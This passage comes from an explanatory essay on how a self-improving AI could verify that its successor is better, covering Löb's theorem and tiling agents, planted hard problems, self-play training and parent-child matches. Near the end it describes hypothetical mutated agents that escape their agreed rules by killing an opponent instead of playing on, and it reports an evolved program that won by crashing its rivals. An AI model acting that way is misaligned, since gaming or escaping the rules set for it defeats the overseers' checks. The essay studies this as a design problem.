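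Proof is therefore an excellent test, but only within a narrow range. Chen and colleagues rank signals for self-improvement, with formal verifiers, such as programs that check proofs, at the top and a system's unaided assessment of itself at the bottom. They find that demonstrated improvement tends to follow this order. Recent systems mostly rely on measurement instead of proof, even when they keep the name "Gödel Machine", as with the Red Queen Gödel Machine described in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026). Others accept a limited risk of error, as in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026).

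### Löb's theorem

Slow computers and doubtful axioms are practical obstacles to choosing a successor by proof. If the child will also rely on proof, the parent would face another obstacle even with true axioms and unlimited time. This obstacle comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

A formal system T that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can express statements about what T itself proves, because numbers can encode proofs. Anyone who relies on T believes, for every statement φ, that if T proves φ, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, however, T can prove this claim about a given φ only if it can already prove φ.

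The argument uses a sentence, L, that refers to itself. L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ", and Gödel's methods show how to construct it. Suppose T can prove that if T proves φ, then φ. T can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose that T proves L.
2. Then T also proves that T proves L, because it can verify its own proof.
3. L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Combining this with step 2, T proves φ.
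4. By the claim we supposed T could prove, φ follows.
5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if T proves L, then φ. But this is L, so T has now proved L.
6. Since T proves L, φ follows by steps 1 to 4 again, this time without any supposition.

For example, nobody has proved or disproved Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A mathematician who trusts T would say that if T proves the conjecture, it is true. But T can prove this conditional statement only if it can prove the conjecture itself. If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, then "if T proves φ, then φ is true" means that T never proves 0 = 1, and so is consistent. A system that proves its own consistency therefore also proves 0 = 1, which is a version of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

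### Why a parent can't approve a child like itself

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modification in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Agents "tile" when each approves a child built on the same principles, so that the design repeats like the tiles on a floor. The simplest such agent has a goal, G, and takes an action b only after proving in T that b leads to G. Ideally, the parent would build a child that follows the same rule and uses the same T, but thinks faster.

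A parent that could predict and check each of its child's actions would hardly need the child. The article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched for them, which gave them good reason to believe that it was trying to win and would do so effectively. This kind of reasoning is called Vingean reflection after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who remarked on how hard it is to write a character more intelligent than the author. In *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent.

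For a parent that relies on proof, this means reasoning about every action the child might take, without knowing which it will choose. The parent would argue that the child will take an action b only if T proves that b leads to G, and that if T proves this, b does lead to G. It would conclude that whatever the child does will lead to G, so building the child is a good idea.

The parent can establish the first premise by reading the child's code, but Löb's theorem blocks the second. T cannot show that its own proof about b would be correct unless it can already prove that b leads to G. The parent therefore has to check the child's actions one at a time, and would have to do the same for an exact copy of itself.

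The obstacle also makes Schmidhuber's theorem seem less reassuring about later generations. A target theorem covers all the rewrites that the child will later make, which may make it very hard to prove. The natural argument is that the child's rewrites will be good because the child will have proved them good, but Löb's theorem rules out this step. A Gödel machine can still approve changes that don't depend on trusting the child's proofs, such as a faster subroutine that returns the same answers.

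### A chain of weaker systems

A parent can prove that a weaker system is reliable. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. T₁ is T₀ plus, for every statement φ, the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ". T₂ adds the same kind of axiom about T₁, and so on.

A parent that uses T₃ can approve a child that acts on proofs in T₂, because T₃ includes the second premise of the parent's argument as an axiom. That child can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The last agent can still act on its own proofs, but it can't approve a successor this way because the series has no theory below T₀. A parent that uses Tₙ can therefore start a chain of at most n successors.

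Starting from an infinite level does not let a lineage continue forever. A parent whose system combines all the finite levels can approve a child at any of them, such as level one million, but that child's descendants must count down from there. Alexander's lineages had to end for the same reason, since each parent ranked above every child it fully trusted.

How much this matters in practice is debatable. A lineage that started at level one billion and rewrote itself every second would last for more than 31 years, and losing axioms would hardly affect the later agents, because engineers rarely need anything beyond ordinary arithmetic. But each parent must still choose a logically weaker child, for reasons unrelated to the child's ability. The theory therefore can't explain how a good reasoner can endorse another just like it, which a theory of good reasoning should do.

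### Ways round the obstacle

Designers could instruct the parent to accept any child that keeps the same rule and the same T. The parent then has to inspect only the child's code, and Löb's theorem is no longer an obstacle. This approach relies on the designers' own belief that T is reliable. Each generation can improve everything except its method for choosing successors, because the rule and the logic behind it are fixed. That may be acceptable for a system with a modest job, but it gives up part of the goal of recursive self-improvement.

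Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for ways to continue the chain instead. One of their constructions is an endless series of systems in which each trusts the next, on the condition that a particular number does not encode a contradiction in standard set theory. If no such contradiction exists, as almost all mathematicians expect, the condition always holds.

Another construction, by Benja Fallenstein, replaces the specific level with an unspecified number, κ. The parent's reasoning has to work for any κ, and its child can rely only on κ − 1. Because the code contains no specific level, parent and child can be identical, but the trust available still falls by one with each generation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extended their results to environments that are partly unknown but follow fixed rules. They had only a crude version for probabilities and expected utility, which a realistic agent would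 need, and they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

An agent can also trust its successors too much. In what Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox, a line of agents has to press a button at least once, on any day. Each day, the current agent either presses the button or leaves the job to its successor, and it leaves the job whenever it can prove that some later agent will press. Suppose each agent accepts that whatever its successor proves is true. It knows that its successor will act only on a proof that the button eventually gets pressed, so it concludes that the button will be pressed and leaves the job. Every later agent reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button, even though each has "proved" that a later one will.

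A deadline would stop this argument, because an agent on the last day couldn't leave the job for later. The chain of weaker systems would also stop it, because the agent at T₀ has no proof that a successor would do the job and has to press the button itself. The falling levels limit the length of the lineage, but they also prevent endless delay, so any method that removes them needs another way to prevent it.

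### Probabilities instead of proofs

Löb's argument requires inferring φ from "T proves φ" with complete certainty, and an agent that thinks its child is right 99% of the time never makes that inference. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason probabilistically. Armstrong's point removed an objection, but it didn't show that such agents would approve children like themselves.

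Doing so requires a theory of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, listed logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection as separate research problems. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published an answer to much of the logical uncertainty problem in *Logical Induction*. Their algorithm assigns a probability to every mathematical statement and revises it as the computation proceeds. We can think of each probability as the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement is true. The algorithm sets these prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

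As a result, the algorithm learns to trust its later self. Roughly, if it assumes that it will later give φ a probability of at least 90%, then under that assumption it already gives φ a probability of about 90% or more. This resembles the belief that Löb's theorem rules out for T, but it is weak enough to avoid contradiction.

The result still doesn't give a parent a way to choose its child. It guarantees good behaviour in the long run but puts no limit on how long that takes to begin, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The result also covers only the later beliefs of the same algorithm. A parent that redesigns its child needs a reason to trust a different algorithm, and it has to choose actions as well as form beliefs.

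Demski and colleagues sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it made its observations. A parent agent has less reason to restrict its child if the child will carry out the plan the parent would have chosen for those circumstances anyway.

One of their assumptions is that the parent makes no error about which choice will be best in the future. A research note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes this by allowing an error of up to ε, and shows that the error does not grow in the final result. If the parent can be wrong by at most 2 units of utility, then no change to its own design can look more than 2 units better than leaving the design alone. The result requires the same error limit to hold for every self-modification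 the parent considers, including those that change what it will later observe.

Even then, the note doesn't guarantee tiling. A parent with a constant error of 2 units might keep replacing sound designs for gains that don't exist, so its error has to shrink towards zero as it learns. It is still an open question how a parent would learn fast enough about children more capable than itself. If it learns by comparing its predictions with what its children do, it is relying on testing again.

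## Testing children on problems that are hard to solve and easy to check

In his first message, Mahoney argued that an agent able to test a smarter one would already be that smart. Five days later, on 20 June 2008, he suggested that the parent could get around this by testing its children on problems that are hard to solve but easy to check.

One of his examples was factoring the product of two random 1,000-digit primes. Another was subset-sum, in which the solver has to find numbers in a list of integers that add up to 0. In the list −7, −3, −2, 5, 8, the answer is −3, −2 and 5. A list of 60 integers has more than a billion billion subsets, but checking a proposed answer only requires adding up its numbers. He also suggested writing a shorter program that prints a particular snapshot of Wikipedia, which the parent can check by running the program and measuring its length. Another suggestion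 was proving theorems, where a machine can check each step. He included winning at chess too, although the parent checks that through a match rather than by verifying an answer.

### How a parent can set a test that it would fail

Suppose the parent multiplies two primes, 101 and 113, and gives the child the product, 11,413. The child could try dividing it by each prime in order until it reaches the twenty-sixth, 101, which divides it exactly, and then answer "101 and 113". The parent can confirm this answer with a single multiplication.

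With large primes, the parent's work is still easy, but the child's becomes enormous. About one in 2,300 numbers of 1,000 digits is prime, and there are quick tests for primality, so the parent can draw random numbers until it has two primes. Multiplying them by the school method takes about a million single-digit multiplications, which is trivial for a computer. No known method would let an ordinary computer recover the primes from the product within the age of the universe. The parent can therefore set a problem that it couldn't solve itself without remembering the primes.

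The parent can delete the primes, because it needs only their product to check an answer. Otherwise, a child that starts as a copy of the parent, including its memories, would inherit the answers. Once the primes are deleted, the parent and child can take the same test on equal terms.

The RSA numbers, a series of such products that a security company published as a challenge in 1991, show how much harder solving can be than checking. On 3 September 2026, an engineer at the AI company Cognition obtained the factors of RSA-260, which has 260 digits. This took about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, worth about $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026). Anyone can check the result with one division, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* points out. The previous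 record, RSA-250, was factored in 2020 and took 2,700 years of processor-core time, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020).

Claude may since have factored a larger number, RSA-896, which is ten digits longer than RSA-260. NDTV Profit's *Has AI Lab Cracked 2048-Bit RSA Encryption?* (2026) reports that Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, showed in September that Claude could do this, but it gives no method or cost. Keys in use today usually have at least 2,048 bits, or about 617 digits. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that breaking one would take about ten billion times as much effort as factoring RSA-260.

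The best general method for large numbers, the number field sieve, factors a number N in a time that grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

where ln is the natural logarithm. Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025), in *Quantum Woof*, describe this as slower growth than any exponential but faster than any polynomial. Multiplication by the school method takes only four times as much work when the numbers double in length. The gap between solving and checking therefore widens as the numbers get longer, and the parent can always set a longer one.

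### Hardness that nobody has proved

Mahoney then argued against his own proposal. "There are no provably hard problems," he wrote, because we know a problem is hard only when many people have tried and failed to solve it.

Taken literally, this is wrong. Complexity theorists have proved that some problems need exponentially growing time, such as finding perfect moves in a version of chess extended to boards of any size, but they have no such proof for problems whose answers are easy to check. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. NP is the class whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Whether P and NP are the same was still an open question on 30 November 2026, according to analysts quoted in The Block's *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic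 result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (2026). If P and NP are the same, polynomial-time methods exist for both factoring and subset-sum.

Subset-sum is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has shown that a polynomial-time method for factoring would do the same, so factoring might be easy even if P and NP differ.

People have often been wrong about how hard a problem is. In the 1870s, according to the University of Maryland's *An Early Idea on Factoring*, the economist William Stanley Jevons thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know which two numbers multiply to give 8,616,460,799. They are 89,681 and 96,079, and a computer can find them with fewer than 9,000 divisions. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA encryption, estimated that factoring a 125-digit product of two primes would take 40 quadrillion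 years with the best method then known. In 1994 an international team factored a 129-digit product after eight months of work.

In November 2026, rumours spread that an AI laboratory had found a polynomial-time method for factoring. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reports that the alarm subsided when the paper people were speculating about turned out not to concern RSA. Nothing confirmed the rumours, although no one had proved that such a method was impossible.

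Existing theorems set an upper limit on the time factoring needs, but not a lower one. That same month, Google published a claim that its AI system Cogentic had improved on the best proven upper limit, which dated from 1992. The new limit has the same form as the formula for the number field sieve, but with 105 in place of 1.92. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) notes that the proof still needs examination. Even if the proof is correct, the new limit for a 260-digit number is far more steps than trying every possible divisor would take, so the improvement matters only for gigantic numbers.

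A parent doesn't need a proof that a problem is hard, because a test only has to be hard for the parent at the time. If the parent can factor 60-digit numbers in a minute but not 70-digit ones, and the child can factor both, the child is better at factoring, even if there is a much faster method that neither of them knows. If a later child discovers that method, the test will detect a large improvement, but the lineage will need a different test from then on.

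### Easy questions from hard problems

Mahoney's next objection was that a hard problem can have many easy instances. For example, it is easy to decide whether any subset of a list adds up to 0 when the list is 1, 2, …, n, because every number is positive, or when it is −1, 1, 2, …, n, because the first two numbers add up to 0. He concluded that choosing a set of hard problems requires as much intelligence as solving them.

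NP-completeness doesn't guarantee a good test, because it concerns the worst case. A test needs average-case hardness, meaning that no fast method solves more than a tiny share of the questions the parent generates. If the parent drew 260-digit numbers at random and asked for any factor, the test would be easy, since about seven in eight such numbers have a factor below 100. The parent could instead use products of two random 130-digit primes, which have no small factors.

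The two primes also must not be too close together, as they are for 11,413. Its square root is about 106.8, and the square of the next whole number, 107, is 11,449. That is 36, or 6 squared, more than 11,413, so the factors are 107 − 6 and 107 + 6. Pierre de Fermat described this method in the seventeenth century. It almost never helps to factor the product of two large primes chosen independently at random.

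The parent can generate hard questions without being able to solve them because it starts from the answer and constructs the question. Computer scientists call such an answer a planted solution. When a phone or server creates an RSA key, it chooses two primes and multiplies them, though it could not feasibly recover the primes from the product alone. To plant a subset-sum solution, the parent can draw 59 large random integers, pick 30 of them, and set the sixtieth integer to the negative of their sum, so that those 31 integers add up to zero.

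A problem with a planted solution isn't necessarily hard. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman built an encryption system on subset-sum problems with planted solutions. Four years later, Adi Shamir, another of RSA's inventors, found a fast way to break its basic version, because the method used to hide the answers left a pattern in the numbers.

Russell Impagliazzo's essay *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995) provides a precise way to state what Mahoney's objection assumes. Impagliazzo imagines a schoolteacher who wants to set problems that the young Carl Friedrich Gauss can't solve, and then show the class the answers. He describes several possible worlds, and no one has ruled out any of them. In "Heuristica", hard problems exist, but finding one takes about as long as solving it, as Mahoney claimed. In "Pessiland", the teacher can easily produce hard problems, but not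 together with their answers. In other worlds the teacher can produce both, and modern encryption depends on our living in one of these. Mahoney's objection could therefore be true, but most cryptographers would be surprised if it were.

The parent doesn't have to know which world it is in. It can try to factor longer and longer numbers until it starts to fail, then begin testing its child at that length. It relies on its designers for the idea of multiplying two random primes, which people trust because of long experience with factoring. But Mahoney's conditions allow this, just as they allow a Gödel machine to have axioms.

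### Comparing two agents

Mahoney also argued that if a problem counts as hard because a group has failed to solve it, solving it only shows that the solver is slightly more intelligent than the group. He wouldn't call this recursive self-improvement unless the lineage could keep improving beyond that group.

When a parent chooses a successor, however, the child only has to beat the parent. Suppose the parent draws 100 products of two primes at each length from 50 to 100 digits and allows a minute for each. If the parent factors most of them up to 70 digits and the child factors most up to 74, the child is better at this task. The child can then become the next parent and repeat the test with its own successor. The lineage may eventually overtake every human team, which it could show by factoring an RSA number that nobody has yet factored.

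The parent has to test both agents on the same hardware, with the same time limit and kind of question, and the questions have to cover the range where the agents' abilities differ. A question that neither agent solves can't separate them, and one that both solve can do so only if the parent also measures speed. With speed included, even an easy problem like long multiplication could rank two agents.

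### Factoring specialists

A lineage that passes these tests may get better only at factoring. I think this is a more serious problem than any of Mahoney's objections.

A program built around the number field sieve factors numbers far better than any person, but it can't play draughts or write a better sieve. If a random change replaced some of a child's general reasoning with sieving code, the child might win every test and then be unable to produce improved children of its own.

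A factoring score can reveal little about the ability behind it. Root.cz reports that the engineer who factored RSA-260 used a known algorithm and existing open-source software. With help from Cognition's AI coding agents, he moved the heavy computation to graphics processors and made the main stage about ten times cheaper than the previous public state of the art. General programming skill improved factoring in this case, but a parent that measured only factoring speed couldn't tell whether its child had become a better programmer or had only acquired a better factoring program.

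Subset-sum is NP-complete, so every problem in NP can be translated into it. A child with a fast method for all subset-sum problems would therefore not be a narrow specialist. It could also factor large numbers and find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one. But this argument doesn't apply to small gains. A child that is 20% faster on random lists of integers may be no faster on the long, unusual lists that come from translating theorems.

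Of Mahoney's examples, compressing Wikipedia probably draws on the widest range of abilities. A program that predicts text well can store it in less space, and rules of grammar, facts and some arithmetic all improve prediction. No algorithm can determine, for every text, the length of the shortest program that outputs it, so there would be no general way to tell when the lineage had reached the best possible compression. But specialised tricks also work here. Entrants to the Hutter Prize, a competition to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia, have saved space by reordering the articles.

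Many other useful abilities are also easy to check, such as planning routes, drawing up timetables and laying out circuits. Software is easy to check when it has an exact specification, but tests cover only the cases they include. Testing a scientific theory may take years of experiments, and judging whether a research question is worth pursuing may take even longer. The ability to design better successors, on which the whole process depends, is also hard to check. The direct test is to let the child produce its own children and evaluate them, and a child that is good at factoring may fail this test.

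### What a weak checker can verify

A solution to an NP problem shows that an answer exists, but there may be no short proof that no answer exists. If a child reports that no subset of 60 integers adds up to 0, the parent has no quick general way to tell whether the report is correct or the search failed. Planted questions avoid this problem because they always have an answer.

*Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, a 1989 paper by Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan, showed how a checker can sometimes verify such negative claims by questioning the program further. Suppose the program claims that two networks of points and lines, G and H, differ in more than their labels. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of them, shuffles its labels, and asks the program whether the result matches G apart from the labels. If the claim is true, a correct program will always answer "yes" when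 the coin chose G and "no" when it chose H. If the claim is false, the shuffled network contains no clue to the coin toss, so the program will answer wrongly half the time on average. A false claim has about a one in a million chance of surviving 20 rounds.

The checker never has to solve the problem itself. The procedure does not show that the program is right about other networks, but a parent can repeat it for each question in its test.

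Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, take this idea further. A checker with limited computing power questions a prover that has unlimited power and may lie. In 1990 Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved that such a checker can verify the answer to any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Theorists believe, but haven't proved, that this class of problems is much larger than NP. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Lund showed that a checker can verify even more by questioning two provers that can't communicate.

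If the problems are as hard as theorists believe, these results contradict the general claim that an examiner must be as capable as the candidate. They apply only to questions that can be stated exactly in mathematical terms. The child also has to justify its answers, which may take more work than finding them.

Mathematical proofs can also be hard to find but easy for a computer to check. In *Математика с ИИ ускорилась*, Alexander Levi describes a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic produced with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Levi reports that two leading Lean organisations declared full confidence in the code, although nobody can yet understand the argument. But Tom's Hardware wrote in early December 2026 that nobody had verified this or the year's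 other major AI-assisted proofs. Even when the software accepts a proof, people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

### Faster search and wider reach

A higher score on checkable problems can mean that a child finds the same solutions faster, or that it can solve problems its parent could never have solved. Chien-Ping Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, separates these effects in an experiment with small logical programs and no language model. Each of the larger programs combines eight true-or-false inputs through a tree of seven gates, and each gate can be AND, OR or XOR. All the gates start as AND, and a search procedure has to change them until the program's output matches a hidden table for all 256 input combinations. Whenever the procedure submits a wrong version, a checker returns a counterexample, a combination of inputs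 on which that version fails.

Lu compared a blind search, which submits each possible version in turn, with a guided search, which considers them in the same order but skips any that conflict with a counterexample it has already received. With all seven gates open to change, there are 2,187 possible tables, and the guided search needed an average of 10.42 submissions, compared with 1,094 for the blind search. Across 36,864 paired runs, on programs with four or eight inputs, counterexamples reduced the average number of submissions but did not change which tables the search could eventually match. Computing time fell by less than the number of submissions, because the guided search still has to examine the versions it skips.

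The search could match more tables when it was allowed to change more gates. When it could change only the four gates next to the inputs, it could match just 81. Lu proves that under this restriction the search could never have matched one of the additional tables, however long it ran. That table's output is true when the first four inputs are all true or the last four are all true.

Faster search is a real improvement for a parent with a time limit. But if its lineage can only search the same fixed set of programs faster, progress will stop once it can find everything useful in that set. The parent can't tell from a rising score whether this limit is near.

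### Systems that invent their own problems

Mahoney also proposed that the agents invent the problems themselves. An agent makes up questions that are easy to check and may or may not be hard to solve, such as finding x when A + x = B. It then makes a modified copy of itself, including its memories, and the two "play to the death". He thought the winner would arguably be a little more intelligent on average, and that the model might be simple enough to test in software. However, he suspected the average child would be worse than its parent and the test would be too inaccurate to compensate.

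Language models can now invent and solve problems of this kind. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues trained a model on programming puzzles it set itself. Each puzzle involves a short Python program, an input and an output. For most puzzles, the model writes the program and chooses the input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. The model must then predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. The interpreter checks its answers. If a program multiplies two whole numbers greater than 1 and the output is 11,413, finding an input is the factoring problem again.

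The model earns one reward for solving puzzles and another for setting them. The reward for setting a puzzle rises as the model's success rate on it falls, but is zero if the model always or never solves it. This discourages puzzles such as factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes, which the model would never solve and so couldn't learn from.

Zhao and colleagues started with a seven-billion-parameter model already trained for programming. After it trained on puzzles it set itself, its average score across programming and mathematics benchmarks rose by 10.2 percentage points to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points although all the puzzles involved code, so practice on one kind of checkable problem also improved its performance on another. Larger models gained more, with the average rising by 5.7 points at three billion parameters and 13.2 at fourteen billion.

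Some of this gain may come from abilities that the model already had. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a mathematics model from the same Qwen2.5 family with random rewards. Its score on a standard set of problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards depended on correct answers. A rising score alone therefore doesn't show that the model learned from the checks.

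Absolute Zero used no puzzles written by people for this training, but its starting model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code. The researchers also supplied the interpreter, the three types of puzzle, the reward rules and the training algorithm, and they measured progress with outside benchmarks. Parent and child never competed. The training algorithm changed the model step by step, without having the earlier version judge the later one. The experiment supports Mahoney's idea that self-made problems can drive improvement, but it doesn't test whether a parent can use them to choose its successor.

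*R-Zero* (2025), by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, shows what can happen without a reliable checker. One copy of a model writes mathematics problems and another solves them, and the most common answer among several attempts is treated as correct. A four-billion-parameter model gained about 6.5 points on mathematics benchmarks. But as the problems got harder over three rounds, the share of majority answers that were right fell from 79% to 63%. Chen and colleagues say one limit on open-ended self-improvement is the need for grounding, a signal that ties the model's judgements to something outside it.

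Yuxiang Wei and colleagues used planted solutions in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025). Their model inserts a bug into working software, writes tests that expose it, and then learns to repair it. A repair always exists because the original code worked. The model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of real programming tasks. The training required no human descriptions of bugs, but it did use software written by people.

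## Matches between parent and child in chess and other games

A parent that tests its child with puzzles needs puzzles of the right difficulty, whereas in a match the difficulty depends on how well the opponent plays. Mahoney described such a test in his message of 20 June 2008. An agent makes a randomly modified copy of itself, and the two agree to play chess and that the loser dies. The survivor then makes another modified copy and plays again. He thought that many rounds of this should produce an agent that plays chess very well.

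### Why the judge can be weaker than the players

An agent can determine that its child is better at chess without being that good itself, because judging a game requires only the rules. Marking a physics essay, by contrast, requires an understanding of the physics. A short program can confirm checkmate by checking that the king is under attack and that no legal move can save it. The parent may be unable to explain why the child gave up a bishop on move 20, but if such sacrifices are good, the child will win more often, and the parent can count the wins.

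A match measures only the relative strength of parent and child, because two beginners can play as close a match as two grandmasters. The result also depends on who moves first. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports a 100-game match in which DeepMind's program AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish. AlphaZero won 25 games as White, who moves first, but only 3 as Black, and the other 72 were draws. Parent and child therefore have to play each colour equally often. They also need some randomness in their openings or their play, because two programs that always choose the same move in the same position will otherwise repeat the same two games.

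### How many games a match needs

Chess players measure strength with a rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. It converts a difference in ratings into an expected score:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is the child's rating minus the parent's, and E is the share of the game points the child should win, counting a draw as half a point. If the ratings are equal, E is 0.5. A lead of 100 rating points raises E to 0.64, and a lead of 10 raises it to only 0.514.

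Luck also affects the score. Ignoring draws, the standard error of a score near 50% over n games, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 0.5/√n. For the child's expected score to stand two standard errors above an even score, E − 0.5 has to equal 1/√n, so

n = 1 / (E − 0.5)²

Detecting a gain of 100 Elo points takes about 50 games (1/0.14²), and detecting a gain of 10 points takes about 4,800 (1/0.0144²).

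A gain one tenth the size therefore takes about a hundred times as many games to detect. A lineage that climbs 1,000 points in ten steps of 100 needs about 500 games. If it climbs in a hundred steps of 10, it needs about 480,000, not counting games against children that are worse. This matters for Mahoney's model because a random change that helps at all will usually help only a little.

### AlphaGo Zero and its 400-game test

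In 2017 DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that replaced its best version only after a newer version won a match against it. In Go, two players place stones on a grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board than their opponent. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the program learned from games against itself, starting with random moves. The best version so far generated the games, and a training process used them to adjust a neural network. After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best version. If it won more than 55% of them, it became the best version and generated the training games from then on.

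The threshold was meant "to avoid selecting on noise alone". Over 400 games the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so 55% is exactly two standard errors above an even score. A network no stronger than the champion would pass about once in 50 matches. But a score of 55% corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points, and a network only 10 points stronger than the champion would pass about once in 14 matches.

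In Mahoney's model, children with such small gains would usually die. In AlphaGo Zero, failing a match did much less harm, because the match decided only which network would generate the training games. Training continued from the latest network whether or not it had won, so small gains could accumulate until a network was strong enough to pass.

After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version that trained for 40 days reached a rating of 5,185. Its strongest predecessor, AlphaGo Master, had a rating of 4,858 and had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. By Elo's formula, a player with a 327-point lead should win about 87 games in 100, and the larger AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 against Master.

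AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced two months later, had no such match. It continually updated a single network and always used the latest version to generate games, without checking that it was better than the one before. It still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. This shows that a lineage of programs can become far stronger without anyone comparing parent and child. It doesn't prove that the match was useless, because AlphaZero also learned from twice as many positions at each training step.

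### Random changes and directed ones

AlphaZero did not need the match because its changes were not random. Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations, which usually leads it to a better move than the network's first guess. Training then adjusts the network so that its guesses move closer to the results of the search and its predictions of who will win move closer to how the games ended. The training method, gradient descent, calculates which direction to change each number in the network to reduce the error. Some randomness remains, mostly in which moves the program tries and which positions it learns from.

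Gradient training eases Mahoney's worry that the average child would be worse than its parent. If the average child is slightly better, a lineage will improve even without a test, whereas one that changes at random depends entirely on its test.

Directed changes are compatible with Mahoney's conditions, because he objected to genetic algorithms for their outside selection, and the random copy was only his example. AlphaZero does depart from his model in that nothing in it chooses a successor. Game results influence which moves the network learns to prefer, but each version replaces the last without having to beat it. If a training step made the network worse, the worse network would generate the next games. AlphaGo Zero, which uses a match to decide whether a new version replaces the old one, is closer to what Mahoney had in mind.

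Random variation can also work in chess. In *A Self-Learning Evolutionary Chess Program*, Fogel, Hays and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to improve a program that played against itself, and its rating rose by almost 400 points. By Elo's formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten out of every eleven game points. But the program started with a way to evaluate positions, which used the values of the pieces and their placement, as well as neural networks that assessed particular sections of the board.

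### Children that don't keep to the agreement

Mahoney saw that a random change might produce a child that doesn't follow the rules. For example, a child that has lost its queen might kill its opponent instead of playing on. Programs have found similar tricks without intending to cheat. An evolved tic-tac-toe player won by making the board so large that its rivals crashed trying to process it.

This problem would get worse over generations. If the agreement that the loser dies is part of each agent's own code, a random change will sooner or later damage that part, and a child with the damage will survive its defeats and copy itself. After many generations, such agents would outnumber the ones that keep the agreement, even if they played terrible chess. The lineage would then be evolving in the ordinary sense, selected only for survival.

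Designers can prevent this with a referee program that runs both players and deletes the loser. But then the referee decides which agent continues, as in a genetic algorithm. A better solution is for the parent to copy the code for the agreement unchanged and modify only the code that chooses moves. The agents then still decide which of them continues, but no generation can improve how they decide. Designers could also get around Löb's theorem by fixing the rule for accepting children, but then no generation could improve that rule.

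### Solved games

A lineage that plays chess perfectly can't improve at it. Experts have long believed that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Mahoney pointed out that agents might eventually prove this, or prove that White always wins, after which they couldn't improve any further.

Draws make matches less informative well before that point. A child that wins 60% of the games that have a winner needs about 100 such games to score two standard errors above even. That takes about 1,000 games in total if 90% are draws, and about 10,000 if 99% are.

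A lineage that has mastered a game can move to a larger version of it. Go works on a board of any size, so the lineage can move to a bigger board, just as a lineage that factors numbers can move to longer ones. But matches between parent and child may not show when the lineage has reached the limit of a game. If they draw every game, both may be playing perfectly, or both may be making mistakes that neither can exploit. *Truth from Zero*, an article from December 2017, discusses how to compare AlphaZero with known cases of perfect play and describes AlphaZero's skill as approaching perfection. Later results in Go suggest that programs of this kind can have serious weaknesses that don't show up when they play each other.

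### Children that lose to their grandparents

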